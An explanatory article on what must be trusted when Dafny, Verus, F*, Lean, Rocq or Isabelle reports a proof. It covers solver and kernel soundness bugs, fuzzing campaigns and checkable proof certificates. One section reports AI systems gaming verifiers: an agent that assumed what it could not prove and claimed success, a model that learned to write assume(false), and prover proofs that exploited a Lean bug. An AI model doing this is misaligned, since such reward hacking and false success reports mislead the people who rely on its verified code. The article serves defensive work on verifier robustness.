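# What must be trusted when Dafny, Verus, F*, Lean, Rocq or Isabelle reports a proof

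## What a "verified" verdict rests on

Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematical proof to establish that a program meets its specification (the formal statement of what it should do) or that a theorem follows from stated axioms. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Verus verifies programs written in Rust, and F* verifies programs written in its own functional language. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are proof assistants, which check proofs that people or machines write about mathematics or software. When any of the six reports success, an error in its software, in the machine running it or in the statement somebody wrote down to be proved can make that report false.

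The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything whose failure could make a "verified" verdict false. According to *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of research on verified software, Rushby introduced the idea in computer security in 1981 to reduce the security of a whole system to the security of some of its parts. For verified software, correctness takes the place of security. The survey also reports Kumar's division of the TCB into three parts: formal models of components such as the processor, components that have no formal model (such as a linker or an operating system), and the tools that check the proofs. *Metamath Zero* (2019), which describes a deliberately small proof checker, points out that code in the TCB need not be trustworthy, and that "correctness-critical" would describe it better than "trusted".

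The six tools follow two designs. Dafny, Verus and F* turn the program and its specification into logical formulas and pass these to an SMT solver, which checks whether any values satisfy a formula over integers, functions, datatypes and the like. They accept the solver's answer without checking it. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle let any software search for a proof, and a small program called the kernel then decides whether to accept it by checking every step.

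### The absolute value, checked by a solver

Take a function that returns the absolute value r of an integer x. In Dafny it could read:

```
method Abs(x: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= 0 && (r == x || r == -x)
{
  if x < 0 { r := -x; } else { r := x; }
}
```

The line beginning with `ensures` is the specification. It needs both halves, because a function that always returned 0 would satisfy r ≥ 0.

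Dafny has to turn this text into a verification condition (VC), a logical formula whose truth implies that the program meets its specification. The code that does so is the VC generator. It can work backwards from the specification. For an assignment, it takes the formula that must hold afterwards and replaces the variable with the expression assigned to it. For an `if`, it produces one implication per branch, with the branch's condition on the left. In the first branch r becomes −x, which gives

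x < 0 → (−x ≥ 0 ∧ (−x = x ∨ −x = −x))

and in the second branch r is simply x:

x ≥ 0 → (x ≥ 0 ∧ (x = x ∨ x = −x))

(The arrow stands for "implies", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or".) The VC is the claim that both lines hold for every integer x.

An SMT solver looks for values that make a formula true, so the verifier sends it the opposite of what it wants to establish. The lecture notes *Automated verification with SMT* show this step for a small Dafny method that triples a number: negate the whole condition, then ask whether anything satisfies the result. For the absolute value, the question is whether some integer x satisfies

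(x < 0 ∧ (−x < 0 ∨ (−x ≠ x ∧ −x ≠ −x))) ∨ (x ≥ 0 ∧ (x < 0 ∨ (x ≠ x ∧ x ≠ −x)))

No value of x satisfies either half of the formula. The left half would be true only if x and −x were both negative, or if −x differed from itself. The right half would be true only if x were both at least zero and below zero, or if x differed from itself. The solver therefore returns "unsatisfiable", which means that no input breaks the specification, and Dafny reports the method as verified.

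Suppose the programmer forgets the minus sign, so that both branches return x. The first implication becomes x < 0 → (x ≥ 0 ∧ …), and x = −1 satisfies its negation. The solver answers "satisfiable" and can return the value −1, which anyone can pass to the function to see it fail. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) builds a verification system around the fact that a "satisfiable" answer comes with a counterexample to test, while an "unsatisfiable" answer comes with nothing to inspect. If a bug in the solver produced "unsatisfiable" for the faulty program, the user would see the same message as for the correct one. A bug in the VC generator could do equal damage. If it dropped the first branch, the solver would correctly answer "unsatisfiable", but only the second branch would have been checked.

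*Agora* (2024), a design for checking compiled code with less trust, observes that verifiers of this kind ordinarily trust their solver completely. This makes them faster, but *The Design and Algorithms of a Verification Condition Generator* (2012) notes that it also makes the body of trusted code considerably larger. The paper mentions that a proof-producing solver could keep the speed with less trusted code, because it returns a record of its reasoning along with the answer, and a small program can check that record afterwards.

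### The same claim, checked by a kernel

In Lean or Rocq, the user defines the function in the proof assistant's own language and states a theorem: for every integer x, abs(x) ≥ 0, and abs(x) = x or abs(x) = −x. If x is negative, abs(x) evaluates to −x. A library lemma then derives −x ≥ 0 from x < 0, and abs(x) = −x becomes −x = −x, which holds because both sides are identical. If x is not negative, abs(x) evaluates to x, so abs(x) ≥ 0 becomes x ≥ 0, which is the assumption of this case, and abs(x) = x becomes x = x.

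Users rarely spell this out. Instead, they call a tactic, a procedure that searches for a proof. *QED at Large* describes how a tactic in Rocq ends by producing a complete proof term, which the kernel then checks. For this theorem, the kernel checks that the two cases cover every integer, that the function evaluates as claimed in each, and that the lemma applies to the hypothesis. The check does not depend on how the tactic found the proof. If the minus sign were missing, the tactic would have to derive x ≥ 0 from x < 0. No rule of the logic allows that, so a correct kernel would reject any proof term the tactic produced.

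In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn compared a program that finds proofs to a professor, who may choose the topics, and a program that checks them to a student, who has to digest whatever comes. Checking is the simpler job, and a short program can do it. *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, by Barendregt and Wiedijk, made this into a standard for proof assistants, the de Bruijn criterion. An assistant meets the criterion if a skeptic can have its proofs rechecked independently by a small program. A formal proof may run to megabytes, but the checking program only has to confirm that each step obeys one of a small number of rules.

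Robin Milner's Edinburgh LCF performed the steps of a proof and then discarded them, keeping only the theorem. This was partly to save memory. Milner had built his first LCF system in 1972 on a Stanford computer with about one megabyte, and stored proofs filled it. To make discarding proofs safe, he gave theorems a protected data type in the programming language ML and allowed only the logic's inference rules to create values of that type. *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (Paulson, 2012) quotes the system's 1979 manual, which states that whatever procedures users write, "all values of type thm must be theorems". *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* (Gordon, 2015) comments on Milner's remark in a 1984 paper that a user could write an invalid tactic but could not produce a false theorem with it.

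Isabelle descends from LCF. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) insists that the two ideas are alternatives. An LCF-style kernel produces no certificate that others can recheck, so a sceptic has to trust that kernel. With a stored proof, the sceptic can write a different checker and trust that instead.

Neither idea fully isolates the kernel from the program around it. *Metamath Zero* gives the example of a proof assistant written in standard C++. Undefined behaviour (an operation to which the language assigns no meaning, such as reading past the end of an array) can corrupt the entire run, including the kernel, even when it occurs in code that nobody counted as trusted. The paper's remedy is to run the checker as a separate process.

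### Soundness, incompleteness and proofs of False

Only a soundness bug, an error that lets a tool accept something false, can make a "verified" verdict wrong. Incompleteness cannot, because it is a tool's failure to accept something true.

Solver-based tools are incomplete, so they often fail to prove true statements without help. *Automated verification with SMT* includes a lemma that the sum of two joined sequences equals the sum of the first plus the sum of the second. The lemma is plainly true, but its proof contains a hint about how joining two sequences interacts with removing the first element. Other queries run until the solver times out. The tool then issues no verdict, and the user adds a hint, splits the proof into smaller steps or gives up. This can take days, but it doesn't lead anyone to rely on a false claim. Incompleteness can do so indirectly, though, if a frustrated user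 adds an assumption that the tool accepts without proof. The verdict then holds only if the assumption is true.

Soundness bugs are worse than their often obscure triggers suggest, because a single contradiction makes every statement provable. The rules that Barendregt and Wiedijk list for ordinary predicate logic include one that derives any statement A from False. Deleting that rule would not help in classical logic. If False is already proved, then assuming "not A" still leaves a contradiction, which proves "not not A" and therefore A. Anyone who can make a kernel accept False, however obscure the method, can therefore give a two-line proof of any theorem, including the statement that the faulty absolute-value function is correct.

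Something similar can happen in the solver-based tools. The verifier adds a prelude to the negated VC in each query. The prelude is a fixed set of axioms that describe the source language's types and operations. If two of those axioms contradict each other, no values can satisfy the query, whatever the program does, and a correct solver may return "unsatisfiable" every time. The statement `assume false` has the same effect inside a single program. Assuming P before a piece of code changes that code's condition C to "P implies C", and "false implies C" is true for any C.

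A rule that looks harmless can let in a contradiction. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* describes an example from HOL, a proof assistant descended from LCF. Early versions let users introduce a new constant c as a name for an existing term t. Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently noticed that t could mention an unspecified type that c did not. For example, t could be the statement "any two elements of the type are equal", which is true of a type with one element and false of the truth values. A user could apply the definition of c to each type in turn and prove both that c was true and that c was false. The developers fixed this by adding side conditions on definitions. The fault lay in the rule itself, so a second checker that implemented the same rule faithfully would have accepted the same contradiction.

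Earlier proofs that never used the faulty rule are as sound as before, and can usually be run again on the repaired version of the system.

### What all six leave to trust

When people use these tools on programs, even a flawless solver or kernel leaves four things outside the proof:

- The specification. A proof shows that the program matches the formal statement, and people have to judge whether the statement says what they meant. They also depend on the software that displays it: Paulson imagines a dishonest contractor who tampers with the parsing and display of formulas.
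- The compiler or code extraction. Dafny translates verified code into languages such as C#, Java and Go, and Rocq can extract programs to OCaml or Haskell. In the example above, x is a mathematical integer of unlimited size. If the compiler stored it in 32 bits, the running function could return a negative number for x = −2,147,483,648, whose opposite does not fit.
- The runtime: the libraries, memory management and operating system under the compiled program.
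- The hardware.

Verification can extend some of these boundaries. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, in Coq, that its assembly output behaves as the source program does. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, still find places where an error could lead to wrong code, including the formal models of C and the target machine, and the way the compiler calls outside algorithms. De Bruijn similarly examined the hardware, the operating system, the compiler and the interpretation of specifications. He saw no way to "an absolute guarantee", though he thought computers were better than people at mechanical checking in every respect.

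### Honest users and programs that search

How much a soundness bug matters in practice depends on who writes the proofs. An honest user who wants a true theorem encounters a bug only by accident, and will often notice when something absurd is accepted. A program rewarded for every accepted proof has no such check. If it tries enough variants, it can find any bug within its reach, even one that ordinary proofs rarely trigger. A long record of few false theorems among human users is therefore weaker evidence about machine-written proofs.

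The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* now separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or set out to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. For honest work, it treats the editor's check marks as enough. In 2022 Paulson thought that designing a proof assistant against deliberate cheating smacked of paranoia. That view was reasonable when the suspect was a crooked contractor, but it is much harder to defend when the proof writer is a program trained on the checker's verdict.

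Some of the evidence concerns shortcuts that don't require a bug. Philipp cites a coding agent that assumed what it could not prove and then reported success, and a model that learned to pass its verifier by writing `assume(false)`. A text search can find these shortcuts, but bugs are harder to spot. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that writes Lean proofs, to an error in Lean's front end that has since been fixed. Three cases are too few to show that training taught the model to exploit the error, but a training process that scored such proofs as successes would reinforce the behavior.

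AI also helps people find the bugs first. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a bug that made a nonsensical short proof of the theorem appear checked in Lean 4.33.1. The security firm found it while testing a code-review procedure with GPT-5.6, and Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.34.0-rc1.

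## Z3, the solver behind Dafny, Verus and F*

Dafny, Verus and F* normally send their verification conditions to Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver that Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner introduced in 2008. They accept its answers unchecked, so a "verified" result from any of them can be no more reliable than Z3.

### From a loop invariant to "unsatisfiable"

*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a small Verus function to explain how a solver works. The function goes through a vector `a` (a list of numbers) and keeps an upper bound, `ub`, which it raises whenever it meets a larger element. The specification requires the returned number to be at least as large as every element. Verus cannot prove this about a loop on its own, so the programmer adds a loop invariant, a statement that must hold before every pass: `ub` is at least as large as every element visited so far. Verus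 must then use separate queries to prove that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the specification at the end.

The query about preserving the invariant is about 6,000 lines long, mostly because of the prelude. Without the prelude, it comes down to four claims, where i is the current position and ub′ is the bound after the pass:

1. 0 ≤ i < len(a).
2. For every j, if 0 ≤ j < i, then a[j] ≤ ub.
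3. ub′ equals a[i] if a[i] > ub, and equals ub otherwise.
4. It is false that, for every j, if 0 ≤ j < i + 1, then a[j] ≤ ub′.

Claim 4 is the negated goal. If the four claims cannot all be true, the invariant survives the pass.

An SMT solver is built around a SAT solver, which handles only truth values. The SAT solver treats "a[i] > ub" as a switch that is either on or off, and the whole of claim 2 as another switch. It looks for a setting of the switches that fits the logical structure of the query. Other modules then check whether that setting is possible for actual numbers and functions. If it is not, they return a clause (a list of statements joined by "or") that rules the setting out, and the SAT solver tries again. When no setting is left, the solver reports "unsatisfiable".

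In Sundance, the solver that Shah and colleagues built, the modules divide the example like this:

- The quantifier module starts from claim 4, which implies that some position breaks the invariant. It names that position k, so that 0 ≤ k < i + 1 and a[k] > ub′. This step is known as skolemization.
- The same module has to choose useful values of j in claim 2, which covers infinitely many. Verus attaches a pattern to the claim, here a[j]. When a term of that shape appears in the query, the module substitutes its index for j. The term a[k] has appeared, so the module adds "if 0 ≤ k < i, then a[k] ≤ ub".
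- The SAT solver splits the problem into cases, according to whether k < i and whether a[i] > ub.
- The arithmetic module finds a contradiction if k < i, because a[k] ≤ ub ≤ ub′ conflicts with a[k] > ub′. Otherwise i ≤ k < i + 1, and the only integer in that range is i.
- The equality module takes k = i and concludes that a[k] = a[i], since equal inputs give equal outputs. By claim 3, a[i] ≤ ub′, which again conflicts with a[k] > ub′.

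Z3 has the same general design, with many more heuristics for choosing what to try. Patterns are also a common source of incompleteness. If no term in the query matches the pattern, the solver never produces the instance the proof needs, and returns "unknown" or runs until the time limit.

### Which wrong answers matter

As in the absolute-value example, a wrong "unsatisfiable" would make Verus accept a faulty function. A wrong "satisfiable", an "unknown" or a timeout only makes Verus reject a function that may be correct, which creates extra work. Cebeci et al. (2025) studied 11 queries on which Z3 was unstable, meaning that irrelevant changes to the input could determine whether it succeeded. They traced six to bugs in Z3 and repaired them with three fixes. Shah and colleagues report that upgrading Verus from Z3 4.12.5 to 4.16.0 broke proofs in six projects that depend on Verus, as well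 as in its own tests and standard library. A team that delays such an upgrade also misses any soundness fixes in it.

Solver researchers often call any wrong answer a "soundness bug", whether the answer is "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". Only a wrong "unsatisfiable", which Kim, So and Oh (2025) call a refutational soundness bug, can make a verifier accept a false claim. The counts below therefore include some bugs that could only make a verifier reject a true claim.

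### What fuzzing found

Until 2019, users had little reason to doubt Z3 or CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. Both had been in development for over a decade, with very few known soundness problems (Winterer 2024, *Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers*). Then researchers began fuzzing them, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and looking for failures. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues that verification tools should be fuzzed as critical software, because a defect in them can undermine the guarantees they give.

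A fuzzer needs some way to know the right answer. Winterer's first technique, Semantic Fusion, builds the answer into the formula. It takes two satisfiable formulas, such as x > 0 ∧ x > 1 and y < 0 ∧ y < 1, and introduces z = x + y. It then replaces some occurrences of x with z − y and some of y with z − x:

(x > 0 ∧ z − y > 1) ∧ (z − x < 0 ∧ y < 1)

The old values of x and y still satisfy this, with z as their sum, so a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" is wrong. The technique exposed 39 soundness bugs, mainly in Z3 and mostly in strings and nonlinear arithmetic (where variables multiply each other). A simpler technique swaps one operator for another of the same type and compares the answers of Z3 and CVC4. It found 1,254 bugs, including 312 soundness bugs across almost every theory. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Christakis and colleagues,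 2020) presented STORM, another fuzzer that looked for bugs that lead to unsound results.

Between July 2019 and July 2024, Winterer's campaign found 1,825 bugs in Z3 and CVC4/cvc5, of which developers fixed 1,333. Of the total, 483 were soundness bugs, 395 in Z3 and 88 in CVC4 or cvc5, and 286 of the soundness bugs appeared in the solvers' default modes. A later experiment that systematically tested the solvers on small formulas suggested that recent versions give fewer wrong answers.

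Soundness bugs have continued to appear since then. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) had GPT-4 read the solvers' documentation and write programs that generate test formulas. It found 45 bugs in about ten million tests of Z3 and cvc5. Most were crashes, but four were soundness bugs, three of them in Z3. Eleven of the bugs involved new or solver-specific theories. Most existed only in development versions, but three in Z3 had gone unnoticed for over six years. *ELFuzz* (2025) lists five more bugs in cvc5, which caused crashes, endless loops or a flawed error message, but no wrong verdicts. *CAST: Continuous Fuzzing for SMT Solvers* (Zhukov, 2026) tested changes to both solvers as developers made them and found 42 bugs in 90 days, 12 of them soundness bugs. These campaigns differ too much in size and method to show a trend, but they show that new code introduces soundness bugs.

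### The part of Z3 that verifiers use

These totals cover everything the solvers can do, but program verifiers need only part of it. Sundance supports quantified axioms with patterns, datatypes, linear arithmetic, and functions about which the solver knows only that equal inputs give equal outputs. These features were enough for 91.3% of the queries in one set of Verus projects, 93.0% of the Dafny queries and 97.1% of the F* queries that Shah and colleagues collected. The remaining queries use features such as nonlinear arithmetic, strings or bit-vectors (machine numbers of fixed width).

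Some recent solver bugs are well outside the features that Dafny, Verus and F* normally use. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes one in finite-field arithmetic, which its team found while testing a verifier for cryptographic programs. Given the equation 2w₀ + w₁ = 4, cvc5 treated w₀ and w₁ as the digits of a two-digit binary number. Such a number cannot exceed 3, so cvc5 answered "unsatisfiable". But the formula did not restrict the variables to 0 and 1, and w₀ = 2, w₁ = 0 is a solution. In February 2026, cvc5's developers merged a fix that moved six lines of code.

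Whether a Z3 bug affects a verifier depends on which Z3 theories and options the verifier uses, as two of the bugs that Philipp reports show. One is in the theory of finite sets. Z3 answered "unsatisfiable" when asked for a subset B of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and for which B ∪ B has four elements, although the whole set qualifies. Verus never uses that theory. The other bug involves integer division, which is common in ordinary programs. Z3 wrongly reported that no integer from −4 to 4 gives a nonzero result when divided by 5 and then by 2. Under the SMT standard's rounding rule, −1 does, because both divisions give −1. Verus avoids this bug only because it leaves a particular Z3 option switched off.

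Nonlinear arithmetic is the clearest overlap between the soundness bugs found in Z3 and the queries verifiers send it. The early soundness bugs Winterer found were concentrated there. When Philipp checked Z3's answers for Verus's standard library, 95.9% of the proof obligations passed. The other 87 still depend on Z3 alone, and many of them involve nonlinear arithmetic.

The evidence for ordinary verified code is reassuring. Philipp's checkers confirmed Z3's answers to all 3,726 queries from 20 Verus crates (Rust packages), although the crates were his own project's code. Shah and colleagues took 21,531 queries from projects that developers had already verified with Z3. Sundance produced proofs for about three quarters of these queries, so Z3 was right on those too, as far as the proof checking can be trusted.

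But these queries mostly come from attempts to prove true things. A program rewarded for every "verified" verdict could try formulas that no honest project would produce. Zheng and Yao argue in *Bounded-Exhaustive Subspace Diversification for SMT Solver Testing* that fuzzing has made solvers more robust but often fails to explore a formula's possible solutions systematically. We can't tell from the available counts how many soundness bugs such a program could reach.

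### Proofs that another program can check

A solver bug cannot produce a false verdict if a reliable checker examines a proof of every "unsatisfiable" answer. The core of such a proof is a list of clauses. Take these four:

x ∨ y, x ∨ ¬y, ¬x ∨ y, ¬x ∨ ¬y

The proof first adds the clause x. If x were false, x ∨ y would force y to be true, and x ∨ ¬y would then fail. With x true, ¬x ∨ y forces y to be true, and ¬x ∨ ¬y fails, so the formula is unsatisfiable. In LRAT, a common format for SAT proofs, each step also lists the clauses it uses, so the checker doesn't have to search for them.

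An SMT proof must also justify the clauses that come from the other modules. Barrett, de Moura and Fontaine, in *Proofs in Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, describe what each module must record. For equality, this is the chain of equal terms. For linear arithmetic, it is a set of multipliers that make the inequalities add up to a contradiction. In the upper-bound example, adding a[k] ≤ ub, ub ≤ ub′ and ub′ < a[k] gives 0 < 0. For an instance of a quantified axiom, it is the term that replaced the variable. Skolemization takes more care because the checker must ensure that a name such as k is new and does not appear in the conclusion.

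Preprocessing is harder to record because solvers rewrite a formula heavily before they start searching. *Generating and Exploiting Automated Reasoning Proof Certificates*, an article about proofs in cvc5, counts 34 preprocessing passes in that solver and 183 rewrite rules for strings alone. To limit the overhead, cvc5 can record a sketch of the proof while it searches, then fill in details only for the steps that the final proof needs. A checker for such proofs takes a few thousand lines of code, compared with a few hundred thousand for a solver.

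The proof rules must still be trusted unless someone proves them sound. Barrett and colleagues describe a faulty rule that survived for years in CVC3, an earlier solver in the same family. A 2007 solver competition exposed an error, and the developers traced it to the rule by rechecking CVC3's proofs in the proof assistant HOL Light.

Z3 has been able to produce proofs since 2008, but it uses a single rule for all theory lemmas, so a checker has to search for the missing reasoning. Program verifiers do not check these proofs. Philipp had AI agents extend Z3 to write detailed certificates instead. Two separately written checkers accepted the certificates for 3,710 of the 3,726 queries, and another tool handled the 16 that involved bit-vectors. Checking took 1,345 seconds, about as long as the 1,405 seconds Verus had needed to verify the code. With checks like these, it matters much less who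 wrote the solver. *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026) describes one built without any human-written code.

Checkers can also be wrong. Philipp found that drat-trim, a widely used checker for SAT proofs, reads a number with a leading zero as octal, so −010 becomes −8 instead of −10. Given a formula that requires x₈ to be true and x₁₀ to be false, with the second requirement written as −010, drat-trim treated the two requirements as contradictory and accepted a proof that the formula was unsatisfiable.

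### Sundance

Shah and colleagues designed Sundance around the features that verifiers need and made it produce proofs from the start. It has 13,612 lines of Rust, excluding its SAT solver, CaDiCaL, and its parser, Yaspar, which are separate projects. Z3 has 519,367 lines of code and cvc5 has 358,294. Sundance does little preprocessing and does not support nonlinear arithmetic, strings or bit-vectors.

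Every "unsatisfiable" answer from Sundance comes with a proof in the eDRAT format. The modules communicate with the SAT solver only by adding clauses, so the proof is a log of those clauses and the ones the SAT solver derives. Keeping the log adds almost no time. Developers can also replace a module without redesigning the proofs, since a new module only has to produce valid clauses.

The tests used four sets of queries, from which Shah and colleagues had removed those that Sundance does not support. They had developed Sundance using one of the two Verus sets and kept the other, from four more recent projects, for the final test. The Dafny queries came from the systems Komodo and VeriBetrKV, and the F* queries from DICE* and vWasm. The table gives the percentage of queries that each solver proved within 60 seconds. Alt-Ergo, another solver for program verification, does not produce proofs.

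| Queries | Number | Sundance | cvc5 with proofs | Z3 with proofs | Alt-Ergo | Z3 without proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verus, development | 2,576 | 83.0 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 79.8 | 99.8 |
| Verus, held out | 4,086 | 90.2 | 95.3 | 97.7 | 82.8 | 99.8 |
| Dafny | 11,674 | 73.7 | 69.8 | 66.5 | 70.4 | 98.0 |
| F* | 3,195 | 56.7 | 54.9 | 97.7 | 59.3 | 97.8 |

The near-perfect scores for Z3 without proofs are weak evidence of its quality, because every query comes from a project that developers had already adjusted until Z3 could prove it. Turning on proofs makes Z3 fail on almost a third of the Dafny queries it could otherwise prove, but on almost none of the F* ones. Sundance has its lowest score, 25.6%, on DICE*, where the median query is 14 megabytes. A team that switched to Sundance today would have to rework roughly a tenth of its supported queries if its code resembled the held-out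 Verus projects, and more than two fifths if it resembled the F* ones.

A separate program, Valido, checked the proofs from these tests and accepted all but one, on which it ran out of time. This takes Sundance's search out of the trusted computing base, which still includes Valido and the SAT proof checker for the clause steps. Valido can also hand theory lemmas to an external SMT solver. Anyone who uses that option still trusts an SMT solver, but only on individual lemmas rather than on a whole 6,000-line query.

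The conversion from the original file to clauses must also be trusted. An eDRAT proof begins after that conversion and cannot record preprocessing, so something else has to guarantee that the clauses match the file. Philipp found a case in which they did not. In solver input, the command `push` opens a temporary section and `pop` discards everything asserted in it. Philipp's test file asserted x = 1 in such a section, discarded it, and then asserted x = 2. The remaining problem is satisfiable, but Sundance ignored both commands, combined x = 1 with x = 2, and answered "unsatisfiable" with a valid proof. Philipp's own verified LRAT checker accepted the proof because it correctly refuted the clauses, even though they did not match the file. By late November 2026, Sundance's maintainers planned to fix this.

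A checker can prevent that error by reading the original file itself and comparing the proof's assumptions with it, as Philipp's SMT checkers do. The proof still covers only the formula in the file, so mistakes made in producing that formula go undetected. Philipp knows of three such bugs in Verus. In each case, Verus accepts a false claim, Z3 correctly returns "unsatisfiable", and the certificate passes. His system checks the last stage of Verus's translation for every query, but all three bugs occur in earlier stages.

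## Dafny and the translation through Boogie

Dafny first translates a program into Boogie, a simple intermediate language for verifiers. The Boogie tool then translates the result into verification conditions, which Z3 checks. If either translation is wrong, Dafny can report a false verdict even when Z3 answers its query correctly.

In his early lecture notes on Dafny, *Specification and Verification of Object-Oriented Software*, the language's designer, Leino, compares this arrangement to a compiler, which also uses an intermediate language to keep problems separate. Other verifiers also use Boogie, including VCC for C programs, so one error in Boogie can affect them all.

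### From Dafny to Boogie

Dafny parses the absolute-value method into a syntax tree, then resolves it by finding each name's declaration and type. An error here changes the claim before the proof begins. If the resolver linked `x` in the postcondition to the declaration of `r`, `r == x` would become `r == r`, and a method that always returned 0 would verify.

Next, Dafny translates the method. Without the heap and type information that Dafny adds, the Boogie version looks roughly like this:

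```
procedure Abs(x: int) returns (r: int)
{
  if (x < 0) { r := -x; } else { r := x; }
  assert r >= 0 && (r == x || r == -x);
}
```

In Boogie, `assert` states a condition that must be proved, `assume` lets the rest of the proof rely on a condition, and `havoc` gives a variable an arbitrary value. A call `y := Abs(-5)` in another method becomes `havoc y`, followed by an assumption that y is at least 0 and equals −5 or 5. Boogie can conclude that y is 5 without using the body of `Abs`. This is sound only because Dafny checks that body separately. If the translator dropped the `assert` but kept the assumption at each call, Dafny would accept any body, and every caller would rely on an unproved postcondition.

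The translator must also give each operator its meaning in Dafny. Integer division in Dafny never leaves a negative remainder, so −7 / 2 is −4 with remainder 1. C# and Java round toward zero and give −3. If the translator also rounded toward zero, Dafny would prove that −7 / 2 equals −3, but a correctly compiled program would compute −4.

Boogie has built-in integers, booleans and maps, but no sequences, sets or objects. Dafny's prelude defines these with functions and axioms. One axiom states that the length of a sequence is never negative. Another states that the first n elements of a sequence s have length n if 0 ≤ n ≤ |s|. Without that condition, the first −1 elements would have length −1, which contradicts the other axiom. The mistake could go unnoticed in any program whose query contains no term that matches the second axiom's pattern.

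The prelude also encodes types. A sequence can hold values of any type, so Dafny wraps elements in a common "box" type and uses axioms to recover the originals. If the axioms let two different values share a box, Dafny could prove them equal by unwrapping it.

Dafny translates the heap, which holds the objects and arrays a program creates, into a map that gives the value of each field of each object. A method's `modifies` clause lists the objects it may write to, and Dafny uses this list to determine what a call to the method may have changed. Leino's notes give the example of an object that contains a number `x` and a smaller object `c`. One of the outer object's methods adds 1 to `x` and then calls a method that may change anything in `c`'s footprint, the set of objects that `c` uses. To prove that `x` keeps its new value, Dafny needs the fact that the outer object is not in that footprint,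 and the programmer has to include this in the outer object's invariant. A translator that treated too much of the heap as unchanged would let a program verify even though the call had overwritten `x`.

Dafny also turns the functions a user defines into axioms. The definition f(n) = f(n) + 1 would let the solver derive 0 = 1, so Dafny requires a proof that every recursive function terminates. A bug in the termination check could therefore introduce a contradiction, even if the user doesn't care whether the program terminates.

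### What Boogie does with the program

Boogie cuts loops, renames variables and then computes a formula. Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers (2021), in *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator*, explain these stages with a small program. `Abs` has no loop to cut, so here is a simplified version of theirs:

```
assume i != 0;
j := 0;
while (i != 0)
  invariant j >= 0 && (i == 0 ==> j > 0);
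{
  j := j + 1;
  i := i - 1;
}
assert j > 0;
```

Boogie cannot follow the loop for an unknown number of passes, so it removes the jump back to the start. It asserts the invariant before the loop, gives arbitrary values to the variables the loop changes (here i and j), and assumes the invariant holds for them. It then follows two paths. One makes a single pass through the body, asserts the invariant again and stops. The other leaves the loop with i = 0 and continues to the final assertion.

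If Boogie missed i when it collected the changed variables, it would treat i as still having its initial value, which is not 0, but would also assume i = 0 after the loop. These assumptions contradict each other, so Boogie would accept any assertion after the loop, including `assert false`.

`Abs` is enough to show the renaming. Boogie replaces each assignment with an assumption about a fresh variable:

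```
either:  assume x < 0;   assume r1 == -x;  assume r3 == r1;
or:      assume x >= 0;  assume r2 == x;   assume r3 == r2;
then:    assert r3 >= 0 && (r3 == x || r3 == -x);
```

Here r3 is the value of r where the branches meet. The method is safe as long as no path constrains the same variable twice. If Boogie used one name for both values of r in `r := x; r := r + 1`, it would assume r1 == r1 + 1. No integer satisfies that, so every later assertion would verify.

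Boogie then works backward to the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition under which no assertion can fail. If H is the formula for the rest of a path, `assert e` gives e ∧ H and `assume e` gives e → H. Writing P for the final assertion, the result for `Abs` is

(x < 0 → r1 = −x → r3 = r1 → P) ∧ (x ≥ 0 → r2 = x → r3 = r2 → P)

Proving this establishes the same thing as proving the condition derived earlier by substitution, but Boogie can define P once and refer to it by name, while substitution copies it for each branch and can produce enormous formulas. If Boogie applied the rule for `assume` to the final assertion, it would assume the postcondition instead of checking it, and the formula would be true whatever the body did.

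Finally, Boogie writes the formula in the solver's language and replaces its own types with functions and axioms. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that this step implicitly requires every Boogie type to contain at least one value. For example, a Boogie function might take a list of elements of some type and return one element of that type. In the solver's version, the function accepts any value, even one that isn't a list, and the axioms still require a result of a particular type. If that type were empty, the axioms could contradict each other, and the solver could then answer "unsatisfiable" for a faulty program.

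### What Dafny accepts without proof

Even a perfect translation passes on whatever the user told Dafny to take on trust. Dafny offers several ways to do this:

- `assume P` lets the rest of a method rely on P.
- The `{:axiom}` attribute marks an assumption as deliberate. On a lemma without a proof, it tells Dafny to accept the lemma as it stands.
- The `{:extern}` attribute connects a declaration to code in another language, such as C# or Java. Dafny cannot check that code against the declared postcondition. It also cannot stop outside code from calling a Dafny method with arguments that break its precondition.
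- A method or lemma may have a postcondition but no body. Dafny has nothing to check, but callers can use the postcondition. A bodiless lemma with the postcondition `false` proves anything in any method that calls it.

`dafny audit` searches a program for such places. It reports `assume` statements, declarations marked `{:axiom}`, bodiless declarations with postconditions, and external declarations with pre- or postconditions. It also flags loops without bodies and methods that the user has allowed to run forever. Each entry includes a suggested remedy, such as supplying a proof or testing the external code.

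A person still has to judge whether each assumption is true. The audit also cannot detect a proof that relies on a bug in the prelude, Boogie or Z3, since such a proof need not contain any declared assumption.

### Bugs that testing found

Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)*, built XDsmith, a tool that generates random Dafny programs along with the verdict that Dafny should give. XDsmith runs each program once, records the values that enter and leave each method, and writes those values into the specification. In one published example, an absolute-value method has the precondition that the input is −42 and the postcondition that the output is 42. XDsmith also adds assertions constructed to be true or false in that run. If Dafny accepts a program with a false assertion, the verifier has a soundness bug. If it rejects a program whose assertions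 are all true, it may have a "precision bug", an avoidable case of incompleteness.

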